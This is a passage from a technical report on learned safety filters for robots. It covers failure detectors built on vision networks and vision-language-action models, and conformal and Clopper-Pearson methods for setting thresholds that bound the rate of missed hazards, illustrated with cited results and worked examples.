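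The table compares a direct convolutional network with the most elaborate composite predictor, which compresses images into discrete codes and forecasts those codes with a transformer. F1 is a combined accuracy score with a maximum of 100. Mao and colleagues use "false positive" for an unsafe case that the network labels safe, so their false positive rate is what this report calls a miss rate.

| Testbed | Steps ahead | Direct: F1 | Direct: misses | Composite: F1 | Composite: misses |
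|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 60 | 88.0 | 27% | 94.6 | 18% |
| Racing car | 180 | 73.8 | 54% | 79.0 | 36% |
| Cart and pole | 10 | 99.7 | 8% | 98.7 | 4% |
| Cart and pole | 30 | 95.2 | 34% | 88.2 | 28% |
| Donkey Car | 30 | 89.0 | 26% | 88.2 | 32% |
| Donkey Car | 90 | 77.2 | 43% | 77.2 | 42% |

Mao and colleagues conclude that composite predictors do better over long horizons. The racing car results support this, because at 180 steps all four composite predictors missed fewer unsafe cases than any of the four direct ones. The physical car results are much weaker evidence. No composite predictor had a higher F1 score than the simple direct network at any horizon, although some missed fewer unsafe cases.

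The F1 scores also obscure how many unsafe cases the networks miss. On the cart and pole, the direct network scored almost 100 at ten steps while missing one unsafe case in twelve. F1 treats "safe" as the class to detect, so when most cases are safe, a network can score very well even if it catches few unsafe ones. All of these miss rates are too high for a filter, but a stricter threshold could lower them, since the predictors chose whichever label was likelier.

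Mao and colleagues argue that predicting a probability of safety suits such uncertain tasks better than predicting a label. The raw probabilities were often badly wrong, but rescaling the outputs on held-out data reduced the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency. For the direct network on the cart and pole at 30 steps, the gap fell from 0.74 to 0.006. For the racing car at 60 steps it fell from 0.072 to 0.008, and for the Donkey Car at 90 steps from 0.28 to 0.07.

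A predictor can have a small calibration gap and still be unable to tell safe cases from unsafe ones. For example, if 90% of cases are safe, a network that always outputs 0.9 has no gap. The Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, also penalises this failure to distinguish cases. For the Donkey Car at 90 steps, the score improved only from 0.27 to 0.22.

They then used conformal prediction to put an error bound on the probabilities. They sorted the predictions into bins, resampled each bin many times, measured the gap between the average prediction and the actual share of safe cases in each sample, and used one of the largest gaps as the bound. With a target of 95%, the bounds contained the true error for 96% of the test data on the racing car and the cart, and 99% on the Donkey Car. The average bound for the racing car was 0.09, so a prediction of 0.90 becomes a range from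 0.81 to 0.99. The guarantee applies to averages over a bin, not to single predictions. Strictly speaking, it also covers only new samples from the same fixed dataset, so it does not account for the chance that the dataset was unrepresentative.

Forecast images also cause a problem because they are blurry and distorted, while the classifier was trained on sharp ones. Mao and colleagues address this without new labels. They make several altered copies of each forecast image, such as by rotating it or changing the contrast, and average the classifier's predictions over the copies. They then adjust the network's weights in one small step to make this average more decisive. On 500 strongly distorted images per testbed, this reduced the miss rate from 53% to 7% for the racing car, from 22% to 17% for the cart, and from 18% to 9% for the Donkey Car. On normal images, it raised the miss rate slightly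 in all three testbeds, with the largest increase being from 0.5% to 1.3%.

These are large gains, but the method increases confidence whether or not the prediction is correct, so it can also make the network more certain of a wrong prediction. It addresses distorted pictures of familiar situations, but not situations that are new to the network. Engineers who want a bound on the misses would have to calibrate with the adaptation switched on, because adaptation changes the network's scores.

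### Starting from a pretrained vision network

Labelled examples of hazards are scarce, so engineers rarely want to train a vision network from scratch. They can instead start with a model already trained on millions of images and either freeze it, training only the layers on top, or fine-tune it, adjusting all its weights for the new task. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared both options with training from scratch. It tested latent safety filters on a simulated humanoid that puts an apple in a bowl without its hand touching the bowl, and on two simulated cars that avoid obstacles.

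The table gives the average number of time steps each robot spent in a failure state per episode, over 50 episodes. The pretrained model here is a version of DINOv2 that summarises each image in one compact vector.

| Filter | Humanoid | Car seen from above | Car with onboard camera | Onboard-camera car reaches its goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.98 | 8.18 | 61.06 | 100% |
| Trained from scratch | 2.82 | 5.96 | 36.04 | 28% |
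| Pretrained, frozen | 1.28 | 4.96 | 48.62 | 44% |
| Pretrained, fine-tuned | 0.42 | 0.60 | 30.68 | 26% |

Fine-tuning reduced violations in 16 of the 18 combinations of vision model and task that Tabbara and colleagues tried, but it often made the filter more cautious. The car with the onboard camera always reached its goal without a filter, but with the fine-tuned filter it reached it in only about a quarter of episodes and still spent half as much time in failure states. Freezing a large pretrained model was not reliably better than training a network for the task. One frozen model increased the camera car's violations to 73.

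The most useful finding for choosing a network is that a good failure classifier does not guarantee a good filter. Among the fine-tuned models tested on the humanoid, the compact DINOv2 version's output had the lowest correlation with the true failure labels (0.45), but it produced the safest filter. A standard ResNet-50 had a correlation of 0.62, yet its filter allowed 5.30 violations per episode, slightly more than with no filter. With only 50 episodes per filter, small differences in the ranking mean little, but the gap between these two filters is large. Recognising a failure in an image is a different task from working out which actions lead to one.

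The filter can check an action by predicting the next latent with the world model and evaluating that, or by using a network that estimates the value of the current latent and proposed action directly. Neither was better with every vision model. With a frozen model called R3M, the humanoid had 8.14 violations per episode using the world model and 1.88 using the direct estimate, because the world model predicted R3M's latents poorly. With a version of DINOv2 that keeps a separate vector for each image patch, it had 1.86 using the world model and 3.52 using the direct estimate. Fine-tuning the vision model complicates the choice because it changes the latents, and training a new world model to fit them takes a day or two. The slowest filter needed 19 milliseconds per decision, well within the tenth of a second the delivery robot has for each one.

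### Reading failure signals from inside a robot policy

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that turns images and a written instruction directly into actions. VLAs succeed in 80–90% of runs on familiar tasks but only 30–60% on new ones. Because a VLA already processes the images, engineers can attach a small classifier to its internal activations instead of building a separate vision network.

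*SAFE* (2025) does this with a network of only one or two layers. In one version, the network converts the activations at each step into a number between 0 and 1 and adds these up as the run goes on. If the total exceeds a threshold that varies over time, the robot stops or a person takes over. The network is trained on whole runs, each labeled only as a success or a failure. On tasks outside its training data, the detector gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best alternative method and 50% for guessing.

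This detector is not a safety filter with a bound on its misses. "Failure" means that the robot did not complete its task, so a run in which it fetches the cup but knocks over a vase can count as a success. The threshold also comes from successful runs only, so it limits how often the detector stops a run that would have succeeded, but not how many failures it misses.

*SAFE* trains on every step of a failed run as an example of failure, even though such runs often begin well. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) first train their detector on signs of trouble in the robot's actions, such as freezing or sudden changes of plan, and then have people mark when the failure began in 15% of the training runs. With this method, the score for distinguishing failing steps from normal ones rose from 77 to 90 for a VLA called π0 on new tasks, on a scale where guessing gives 50. For another VLA, OpenVLA,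 the same detector was no better than guessing at predicting which runs would fail. OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, so there are no overlapping plans to compare.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that doesn't need examples of failures, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect. It raises an alarm if the VLA's activations are far from those on its training data, or if successive action plans keep contradicting each other. Each signal worked well on some tasks and poorly on others, so combining them was more dependable than using either alone.

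*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) trains and calibrates a failure detector on deliberately altered scenes, with added clutter or reworded instructions, to prepare it for new surroundings. This improved on *SAFE* in simulation and on a real arm, but the absolute results were still weak. With π0 on the real arm, the F1 score for detecting failures rose from 0.41 to 0.54, while declaring every run a failure would have scored 0.73. Rajaprakash and colleagues also acknowledge that the altered scenes do not restore the formal guarantee when the robot meets something different.

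In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to bound the share of failures a detector misses. From each failed run, they train only on the part before things go wrong, so that the detector learns what leads up to a failure. They then look for a threshold that meets two targets at once with 90% confidence: a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum share of failures caught before they happen. If no threshold meets both, the method returns none, which is valuable to know before deployment. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 repetitions of their experiment, depending on the targets.

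When the method returned a threshold, both targets always held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40–86% of cases and the early-detection target in 57–90%. This is much better than older calibration methods, which met their false-alarm target on new tasks at most 21% of the time, but it is not a guarantee. Early detection also remains difficult. On new tasks with a real robot, the detector scored 26 out of 100, while random alarms would score about 20 at best.

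### How a planner finds the classifier's mistakes

A classifier's miss rate applies to hazards drawn from a particular population. A planner's actions do not come from that population, because the planner searches through many candidates and keeps those the classifier accepts. This selection tends to pick out the classifier's errors.

Suppose a person steps out so close to the delivery robot that all 64 of its stored trajectories are hazards and the only safe response is to brake. If the classifier misses each hazard independently with probability 1%, the chance that it accepts at least one is

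1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 47%.

The planner discards every other candidate, so it will take the hazardous action that the classifier accepted. A 1% miss rate therefore makes the robot fail to brake in nearly half of such scenes, and with 500 candidates it would fail in more than 99% of them.

A planner can choose a hazardous trajectory even when safe ones are available, because it often ranks the hazardous ones highest. If 20 of the 64 trajectories clip a chair and are also the 20 fastest, a planner that takes the fastest accepted trajectory will choose a hazardous one in 18% of scenes.

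In practice the errors are not independent, because neighbouring trajectories cross almost the same floor and the classifier judges them all from one image. If it either misses all 64 hazards or none, the chance of accepting at least one stays at 1%. If the 64 form eight groups of eight that the classifier always gets right or wrong together, the chance is about 8%. If no two misses ever occur in the same scene, it is 64%. The miss rate alone therefore only narrows the chance to between 1% and 64%, and engineers can't assume it is near 1% without measuring it.

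The same effect can occur in the other designs. A switching filter avoids it only if the nominal policy proposes its action without using the classifier. Letting the policy retry until an action passes turns the process into a search. A latent safety filter searches during training, since its equation takes the maximum of V over all actions. If the world model wrongly predicts that one of those actions is harmless, the maximum will tend to favour that action, and the safety policy may learn to rely on an escape that does not exist.

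One remedy is to calibrate on the action that the planner chooses. Engineers fix the planner, the library and the threshold, run the whole system on fresh scenes, and check each chosen action by carrying it out and braking. If the system chooses no hazardous action in 459 independent scenes, the earlier calculation gives 99% confidence that it chooses one or more hazardous actions in at most 1% of such scenes. Every scene should contain hazardous candidates, or the result will look good only because most scenes are easy. However, the result holds only for that exact system. If the engineers change the threshold or make the planner favour speed a little more, the system will choose different actions and they will need to test it on new scenes.

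The alternative is to bound the error over all candidates at once, which can be done crudely by requiring a miss rate of at most 1%/64, or about 0.016%, for each candidate. The chance of accepting any hazard among the 64 candidates is then at most 1%, however the errors are correlated. But showing such a low miss rate with 99% confidence requires testing about 29,500 hazards without a miss, compared with 459 for a miss rate of 1%.

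Treating each scene as one example is more efficient. Engineers score every hazardous candidate in the scene and keep only the lowest danger score, which belongs to the hazard that looks safest. A threshold below that score rejects every hazard in the scene, whichever one the planner would have preferred. Calibrating on these lowest scores accounts for the correlation, but it produces a stricter threshold than calibrating on single actions, so the robot will refuse more actions that are safe.

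Chen and colleagues avoid the problem in another way, by bounding errors about the other car instead of errors about the planner's own options. If the other car makes one of the marked manoeuvres, then every path that avoids all of them is clear of that car, and the planner can compare as many paths as it likes. They prove that, after tuning the 17 thresholds on N independent recordings, the probability that the true miss rate exceeds ε is at most

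Σⱼ₌₀¹⁸ C(N, j) εʲ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ʲ.

The first term, (1 − ε)ᴺ, is the one used to get 459 for a single fixed threshold. The other terms account for choosing 17 thresholds using the same data. With 63,786 recordings, the formula gives a bound of about 0.05% at 99% confidence. The paper lists a slightly lower bound of 0.039%, and the rate on separate data was 0.016%. The bound covers one prediction about one car. With seven cars nearby, the chance that at least one makes an unmarked manoeuvre could be up to seven times as high.

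## Setting the threshold so that few hazards are missed

A lower threshold on the danger score lets fewer hazards through but makes the robot brake unnecessarily more often. Engineers who want a miss rate below 1% need labelled hazards to choose the threshold, because setting it to 0.01 doesn't guarantee that rate.

### Why the score is not a probability

Ordinary training does not make a network's output between 0 and 1 the probability of a hazard. It keeps pushing the scores of hazards towards 1 and those of safe actions towards 0, even after the network classifies every training example correctly. Park and colleagues suggest that this is why networks are often overconfident. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they found that a network's confidence differed from its accuracy by 4.8 percentage points on average. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw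 outputs by a single number fitted on held-out data, reduced the gap to 1.7 points.

Tests in the indoor navigation simulator also included two thresholds chosen by treating the classifier's score as an accurate probability. One was 0.5, and the other equaled the permitted share of unsafe runs. The robot exceeded the permitted share with the first threshold, and also with the second when the permitted share was 3%.

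Scores also depend on how common hazards were in the training data. Suppose engineers train the delivery robot's network on equal numbers of hazards and safe actions, and it gives an action a score of 0.5, which is accurate for that mix. In the corridors, where only 1% of proposed actions are hazards, this action has about a 1% chance of being a hazard.

Even accurate probabilities would not determine the miss rate. If 1% of actions are hazards and the network gives every action a score of 0.01, its scores are correct on average, but a filter with a threshold of 0.02 would accept every action, including all the hazards.

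### Testing a fixed threshold

Suppose the engineers have already chosen a threshold, perhaps by trial and error on development data. They can test it on n fresh hazards and count the misses, s. If the hazards are independent and the true miss rate is θ, the count follows a binomial distribution, as the number of heads does in n tosses of a biased coin. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the largest θ at which so few misses would not be too surprising:

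upper bound = the largest θ for which Σᵢ₌₀ˢ C(n, i) θⁱ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≥ α.

The sum is the probability of seeing s misses or fewer, and 1 − α is the confidence. Park and colleagues note that the same limits are quantiles of a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1. The upper bound is the 1 − α quantile of Beta(s + 1, n − s), which standard statistics packages can compute.

With no misses, the sum has only one term, (1 − θ)ⁿ, and the bound becomes 1 − α^(1/n). For 299 hazards and 95% confidence this is

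1 − 0.05^(1/299) = 0.997%,

so 299 hazards without a miss support a miss rate below 1%. With 298 hazards the bound is 1.0002%, which is just too high. Park and colleagues use the two-sided version of the interval, which also gives a lower limit and splits α between the two ends. It would put the upper limit at 1.2% for the same data. A safety claim needs only the upper limit, so engineers can spend all of α there.

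If the classifier misses even one of the 299 hazards, the upper bound on its miss rate rises to about 1.6%. To support the 1% claim, the test must include 473 hazards if the classifier misses one of them, and 628 if it misses two.

Engineers have to choose the number of test hazards before they start testing. Suppose they test 299, see one miss, and add another 174 to reach 473. A classifier with a true miss rate of 1% would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it has two chances to pass.

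The interval is called exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself and not an approximation, which matters when error rates are small. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) compares several bounds and recommends the exact binomial one whenever each outcome is simply right or wrong. Hoeffding's inequality is a simpler bound that the paper gives as an illustration. With it, 299 hazards without a miss would show only that the miss rate is below 7.1%, and it would take almost 15,000 to show that the rate is below 1%.

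The hazards must also be independent, so 299 frames from a few drives, many showing the same chair, would not support the claim.

### Ranking the hazards to choose a threshold

Clopper-Pearson tests a threshold that already exists. Conformal calibration produces one from the scores of the calibration hazards. Let ε be the permitted miss rate, which Mootz and colleagues write as δ. The procedure has four steps:

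1. Finish training the classifier and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. Collect n hazards that played no part in training, from the same population as the hazards the robot will meet, and compute their scores.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and let k be the whole part of ε(n + 1).
4. Use the k-th smallest score as the threshold, and refuse every action that scores at or above it.

With 199 hazards and a 5% level, k is 0.05 × 200 rounded down, which is 10. The threshold is the tenth smallest score, so the filter would have accepted nine of the calibration hazards.

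The proof that this works needs only the ranks of the scores. Take a new hazard with score s, and suppose that the filter misses it, so that s is below the k-th smallest calibration score. Then at most k − 1 of the calibration scores are as low as s. In a line-up of all n + 1 scores from lowest to highest, s must therefore stand in one of the first k places. If the new hazard and the calibration hazards are exchangeable, s is equally likely to stand in any of the n + 1 places. The probability of a miss is therefore at most

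k / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

Tied scores can only make a miss less likely, because the filter refuses an action that scores exactly at the threshold. The argument does not depend on the shape of the score distribution or on how the network works.

By the same ranking argument, a 1% level needs at least 99 hazards. The strictest threshold available from calibration is the lowest calibration score, and a new hazard scores below all n calibration hazards with probability 1/(n + 1). That probability is exactly 1% with 99 hazards but slightly higher with 98, in which case k is 0 and the only way to meet the target is to refuse everything. Luo and colleagues give the requirement as roughly 1/ε data points.

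Kim and colleagues used this method for the rice bottle, with 50 recorded spills and a level of 12%. Since 0.12 × 51 rounds down to 6, they set the threshold at the sixth-lowest failure probability the model predicted for those spills.

Engineers should calibrate on hazards alone, not on hazards and safe actions together. If 1% of the delivery robot's proposed actions are hazards, a filter that accepts everything is right 99% of the time but misses every hazard. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, found a milder form of this problem in spam detection. He set an overall error level of 5% and calibrated on 999 messages, including both spam and ordinary email. Averaged over eight repetitions, the error rate was 3.6% for ordinary email but 9.1% for spam. When he calibrated the two kinds separately, both rates were about 5%.

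The same calibration can be done separately for a particular kind of hazard. In the maze experiment, the filter on the planner's latent missed many more of the block hazards than its average miss rate suggested. Calibrating on those hazards alone would have shown how strict the threshold had to be for them. At a 2% level, this would require at least 49 block hazards.

This subdivision cannot usefully extend to individual images. Vovk proved that if a method guarantees an error rate of at most ε for every individual input, whatever the data distribution, it can almost never rule out any label. A filter with such a guarantee for every image would therefore have to treat nearly every image as a possible hazard and brake.

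### What the conformal bound averages over

The 5% miss rate from the ranking argument is an average over random draws of both the calibration hazards and the new hazard. Once the engineers have collected one calibration set, the threshold and its true miss rate are fixed, and that rate may be higher or lower than 5%.

If the hazards are independent and their scores never tie, the share of all possible hazards that score lower than a given calibration hazard is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the classifier. The filter's true miss rate is the k-th smallest of n such shares, so it exactly follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. If scores can tie, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that the same distribution is still a worst case.

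With 199 hazards and a 5% level, the true miss rate follows a Beta(10, 190) distribution. Its mean is 10/200, or 5%, as expected from the ranking argument. But if many teams each collected 199 hazards and followed the procedure correctly, about 46% of them would deploy a filter that misses more than 5% of hazards. One team in 20 would have a miss rate above 7.8%, and another one in 20 would have a rate below 2.8% and a stricter filter than necessary.

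The true error rate varies more when the calibration set is smaller. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) gives an example with 30 calibration points and a 10% error level. The true error rate has about a 15% chance of exceeding 15% and about a 4% chance of exceeding 20%. For the 50 spills that Kim and colleagues used, the same calculation gives a 44% chance that the true miss rate was above the 12% target.

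A manufacturer that calibrates hundreds of robots separately, each on its own site, can expect the average miss rate across the fleet to be within the target. For a single robot with a single calibration set, it is more useful to know how likely its threshold is to be too loose.

### Choosing a stricter threshold that holds with stated confidence

Engineers can get a guarantee for their own threshold by choosing a lower rank than k. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) describes this method for any classifier that outputs a score, in any setting where one kind of error, such as telling a cancer patient that they are healthy, is much worse than the other.

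Suppose the threshold is the j-th smallest hazard score. Let t be the score below which exactly a share ε of all possible hazards lie. The true miss rate exceeds ε only if the threshold is above t, and that happens only if fewer than j calibration hazards scored below t. Each one does so with probability ε, so the number that do is binomial, and

P(true miss rate > ε) = Σᵢ₌₀ʲ⁻¹ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ.

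The engineers use the largest j for which this probability is no more than the risk they are willing to take. For 199 hazards and a 5% limit, the options look like this:

| Threshold | Average miss rate | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10th smallest score | 5% | 46% |
| 6th smallest | 3% | 6.4% |
| 5th smallest | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 4th smallest | 2% | 0.9% |
| Smallest | 0.5% | 0.004% |

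For 95% confidence, the threshold should be the fifth smallest score, and for 99%, the fourth smallest. These choices lower the threshold and so cause more refusals, but the effect shrinks as the calibration set grows. With 1,999 hazards, roughly the 84th smallest score is enough for 95% confidence, and the average miss rate is 4.2%, much closer to the limit.

Tong and colleagues also tested thresholds set without this correction, using 1,000 simulated datasets. Each dataset had 1,000 points, half from the class that mattered more. For each one, they picked the loosest threshold that kept the observed error on that class at or below 5%. Only about half of the classifiers had a true error below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the error over five subsets of the data, did no better. An observed miss rate of 5% on the calibration data is therefore poor evidence that the true rate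 is below 5%.

No choice of rank can make up for having too few hazards in the calibration set. Even a threshold at the lowest score may be too high if the set contains only easy hazards. With 99 calibration hazards, that threshold has a 37% chance of missing more than 1% of hazards. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that the calibration set therefore needs a minimum number of hazards, though the training set does not. The table shows this minimum for three miss rates.

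| Permitted miss rate | On average | With 95% confidence | With 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The numbers for 1% with stated confidence match those for testing a fixed threshold with no misses, because a threshold at the lowest calibration score accepts none of the calibration hazards. In general, a threshold at the j-th smallest score accepts j − 1 of them, and the formula above is the Clopper-Pearson sum for j − 1 misses.

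### Searching for the threshold on the same data

This agreement may seem suspicious, because Clopper-Pearson assumes that the threshold was fixed before the test, yet here the engineers choose it after looking at the scores and get the same bound. Normally, when engineers choose the best of many options on a dataset, that option's results on the dataset overstate how well it will do on new data.

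Bates and colleagues explain that a threshold is an exception because raising it can only add misses, so the true miss rate never falls as the threshold rises. Their method, risk-controlling prediction sets, computes an upper confidence bound on the miss rate at every threshold. It starts from the lowest, strictest threshold and raises it as long as the bound stays below the target.

Their proof uses the threshold t at which the true miss rate equals the target. The engineers don't know t, but it doesn't depend on their calibration data. If their search ends at a threshold with too high a miss rate, it must have passed t, so the upper bound on the miss rate at t must have been below the target. That bound was wrong, because the true rate at t equals the target. With 95% confidence bounds, this happens at most 5% of the time. Errors in the bounds at other thresholds don't matter, so the engineers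 can search as finely as they like.

The method also works when some errors are worse than others. Bates and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system, for which overlooking a stroke is far worse than other errors. Engineers could similarly assign a larger loss to missing a full-speed collision than to missing a light touch, and bound the average loss, as long as a stricter threshold never increases it.

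Comparing different networks on the same hazards requires a stricter test, because networks, unlike thresholds, have no natural order from strict to loose. Suppose engineers test ten networks on the same 299 hazards, and each has a true miss rate of 1%. Each network has about a 5% chance of catching all the hazards. If their errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will, and the engineers would wrongly certify that network as having a miss rate below 1%. To allow for ten candidates, they can require 99.5% confidence for each, which takes 528 hazards without a miss instead of 299. They can avoid needing the extra hazards by choosing the network on separate development data and using the calibration hazards only to set its threshold.

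### Why training examples cannot be reused

The threshold should be calibrated on hazards that were not used to train the network, even though labelled hazards are expensive. In an extreme case, a network could memorise its training hazards, giving each of them a score of 1 and every other action a score of 0. Calibrating on the training hazards would then put the threshold at 1, and the filter would miss every new hazard despite catching all the training ones.

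Real networks do this to a lesser degree. They score hazards they trained on higher than new ones, so a new hazard tends to rank near the bottom. The ranking argument then fails, because it requires the new hazard to be equally likely to take any rank. It also fails if engineers use the calibration set to decide when to stop training or which images to feed the network.

*Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) notes that holding examples back will probably make a model less accurate, because it trains on only part of the data. PAC-Bayes bounds use a different argument, which can give a guarantee from the training data itself.

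A special form of conformal prediction can also reuse the data. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, built a warning system from as few as about 25 unsafe examples. People watched a robot's runs and stopped any that became unsafe. The system stores the state at which each unsafe run ended and raises an alarm when the robot comes within a certain distance of any stored state.

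To set that distance, the method leaves out each stored state in turn and measures how far it is from its nearest neighbour among the others. This is valid because it scores the new state and the stored ones in the same way, each against all the others. Normally this kind of calibration requires a new calculation for every state the robot meets, but Feldman and colleagues prove that a single precomputed threshold is enough for nearest-neighbour distances. The shortcut depends on that simple scoring rule. A deep network would have to be retrained for each example left out.

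### A useless classifier can meet the bound

The ranking argument holds even if the classifier is useless. Suppose it ignores the image and gives each action a random score between 0 and 1. With 199 hazards and a 5% level, the tenth smallest score will be around 0.05. The filter will miss about 5% of hazards, as intended, but it will also refuse about 95% of safe actions. If the classifier gives every action the same score, the threshold equals that score and the filter refuses every action.

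So the classifier's quality can be judged only from its refusals, not from the bound on misses. Mootz and colleagues showed this in their maze by training the same small classifier on different inputs and calibrating each version at several levels. The table gives the share of safe actions that each version refused.

| Classifier's input | 0.2% level | 1% | 2% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
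| Ball's position and speed only | 84% | 69% | 56% | 37% | 8% |
| Planner's latent | 67% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 4% |
| Separate safety latent | 28% | 21% | 16% | 11% | 4% |
| Full state, including the block's position | 60% | 38% | 26% | 16% | 5% |

The classifier in the first row has no information about the block, yet its bound is as valid as the others. It meets the bound at the 2% level by rejecting more than half of all safe actions. The choice of input makes the most difference at the strictest level, where the threshold depends on the lowest-scoring hazard in the calibration set, and almost none at the 20% level, where a filter may miss one hazard in five.

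In the last row, the classifier that used the full state refused more safe actions than the one that used the separate safety latent, even though the full state contains everything that determines whether an action is safe. The refusals therefore depend partly on how easily a small network can use its input, not only on what information the input contains, so these figures don't directly measure that information.

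### From missed hazards to leaving the backup set

Mootz and colleagues connect the conformal bound to the robot's behaviour with a theorem about one step. Suppose the robot is in the backup set, so that it can still brake safely, and the filter uses the conformal threshold at level ε. The theorem has two parts:

- If the proposed action is a hazard, the filter accepts it with probability at most ε.
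- After the filter's decision, the robot leaves the backup set in that step with probability at most ε.

The ranking argument proves the first part. The second part follows because braking keeps the robot in the backup set, so the robot can leave that set only if the filter accepts a hazard.

The first part assumes that the engineers fixed the image encoder and classifier before seeing the calibration hazards, that there are at least 1/ε − 1 of those hazards, and that their scores are exchangeable with the new hazard's score. The second part also assumes, like the earlier induction argument, that motion is deterministic and that there is a suitable backup and resting set.

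The second part is loose because most proposed actions are not hazards. If one in six is a hazard, as in the maze data, the chance of leaving the backup set at a given step is at most ε/6, or about 0.3% when ε is 2%. Both parts apply to only one step and average over the calibration set.

Mootz and colleagues set aside 600 episodes for calibration, of which 598 contained a hazard that began in the backup set. They took one hazard from each of these 598 and set a target miss rate of 2%. Since 0.02 × 599 rounds down to 11, they used the 11th smallest score as the threshold. By the Beta calculation, a threshold chosen this way has a 35% chance of giving a true miss rate above 2%. Using the seventh smallest score would have kept the rate within 2% with 95% confidence.

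Because they took one hazard per episode, their bound gives every episode equal weight, however many hazards it contains. They measured the miss rate on the test data the same way, computing it within each episode and then averaging across episodes.

### Measuring how much a latent forces a filter to refuse

Mootz and colleagues wanted to know to what extent the latent itself determines the number of safe actions a filter refuses. A filter that relies on the latent cannot distinguish a safe case from a hazard if both have the same latent and proposed action.

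In real data, two images almost never have exactly the same latent, so similar latents are grouped into 100 clusters. Actions are grouped into nine bins by the overall direction and strength of the push. Each combination of a cluster and a bin is a *cell*. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains at least one hazard.

Here is a small invented example with 100 safe actions and 15 hazards:

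| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 9 |
| D | 0 | 5 |

Cells B and C contain both safe actions and hazards, so the overlap is (30 + 20) / 100, or 50%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and misses none of these hazards can accept everything in A but must refuse everything in B, C and D, including 50 of the 100 safe actions. This argument proves their result that the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions such a filter can refuse without missing a hazard in the data.

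The example also shows that a single hazard can change the overlap a lot. The one hazard in cell B accounts for 30 of the 50 refusals, and a filter allowed to miss it would refuse only 20% of safe actions. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. With very small cells, every example would have a cell to itself and the overlap would be zero for any latent. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing latents at the same resolution, but a single figure means little on its own.

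A trained classifier can also refuse fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests, because it can make different decisions within a cell. On the separate safety latent, the overlap was about 45%. A filter with one decision per cell refused 42–44% of safe actions in the test data, while the calibrated classifier refused 16%.

### Three ways to use the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap and the calibrated filters to compare three designs that differ in where the safety labels enter the training:

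- *Planner latent.* The world model trains without safety labels, and a classifier learns to predict hazards from its latent of 192 numbers.
- *Jointly trained latent.* The world model also learns to predict the safety labels during its own training, so the planner's kind of latent should retain more of what matters for safety.
- *Separate safety latent.* A second, smaller image encoder trains only on the safety labels. Its latent has 20 numbers, of which four are the ball's measured position and velocity.

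All three receive the same images and measurements, and the same planner proposes the actions for each. The table shows the results at the 2% level. The last four rows come from 150 episodes with the planner in control. Of these, the figures for goals reached and for stopping short use only the 109 episodes in which the block did not cut the ball off from its goal.

| | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety latent |
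|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Stopped short of the goal | 61% | 68% | 22% |
| Episodes ending in wall contact | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Episodes ending in block contact | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The separate encoder is the most useful of the three. Without any filter, the planner reached 72% of goals, but 37% of episodes ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11% with it hitting the block. The separate encoder's filter prevented most of these contacts, and the planner still reached 72% of goals. With a reference filter that had access to the full state, the planner reached 74% of goals, with 3% wall contacts and no block contacts.

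Adding safety labels to the world model's training helped little. In the earlier test on paired scenes, the jointly trained filter classified both scenes correctly in only 10% of pairs, compared with none for the filter on the planner's latent. The world model's other training objectives apparently left the latent little capacity to represent the block. Mootz and colleagues trained each of the first two designs only once, and the joint training used a single fixed weight for the safety labels. A different weight might have produced a better result.

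The separate encoder's filter, however, let the ball hit a wall in 6% of episodes, or about nine of the 150, more than either of the other designs. The other two filters had fewer contacts partly because they stopped the ball so often. For the separate encoder, the planner experiment also used a slightly different filter from the rest of the table. Its classifier had trained together with the encoder and refused 19% of safe actions in the logged data instead of 16%.

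The 2% level applies to single hazards among the random actions in the logged data. It does not apply to whole episodes or to actions that a planner chooses, so it is consistent with the 7% of episodes that ended in a contact. Mootz and colleagues leave extending it to planned actions for future work, along with tests on other world models and on physical robots.

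## Bounding the risk of a whole run

Suppose the delivery robot meets 100 hazards on a long delivery, and its classifier misses each one independently with probability 1%. The chance that it misses at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

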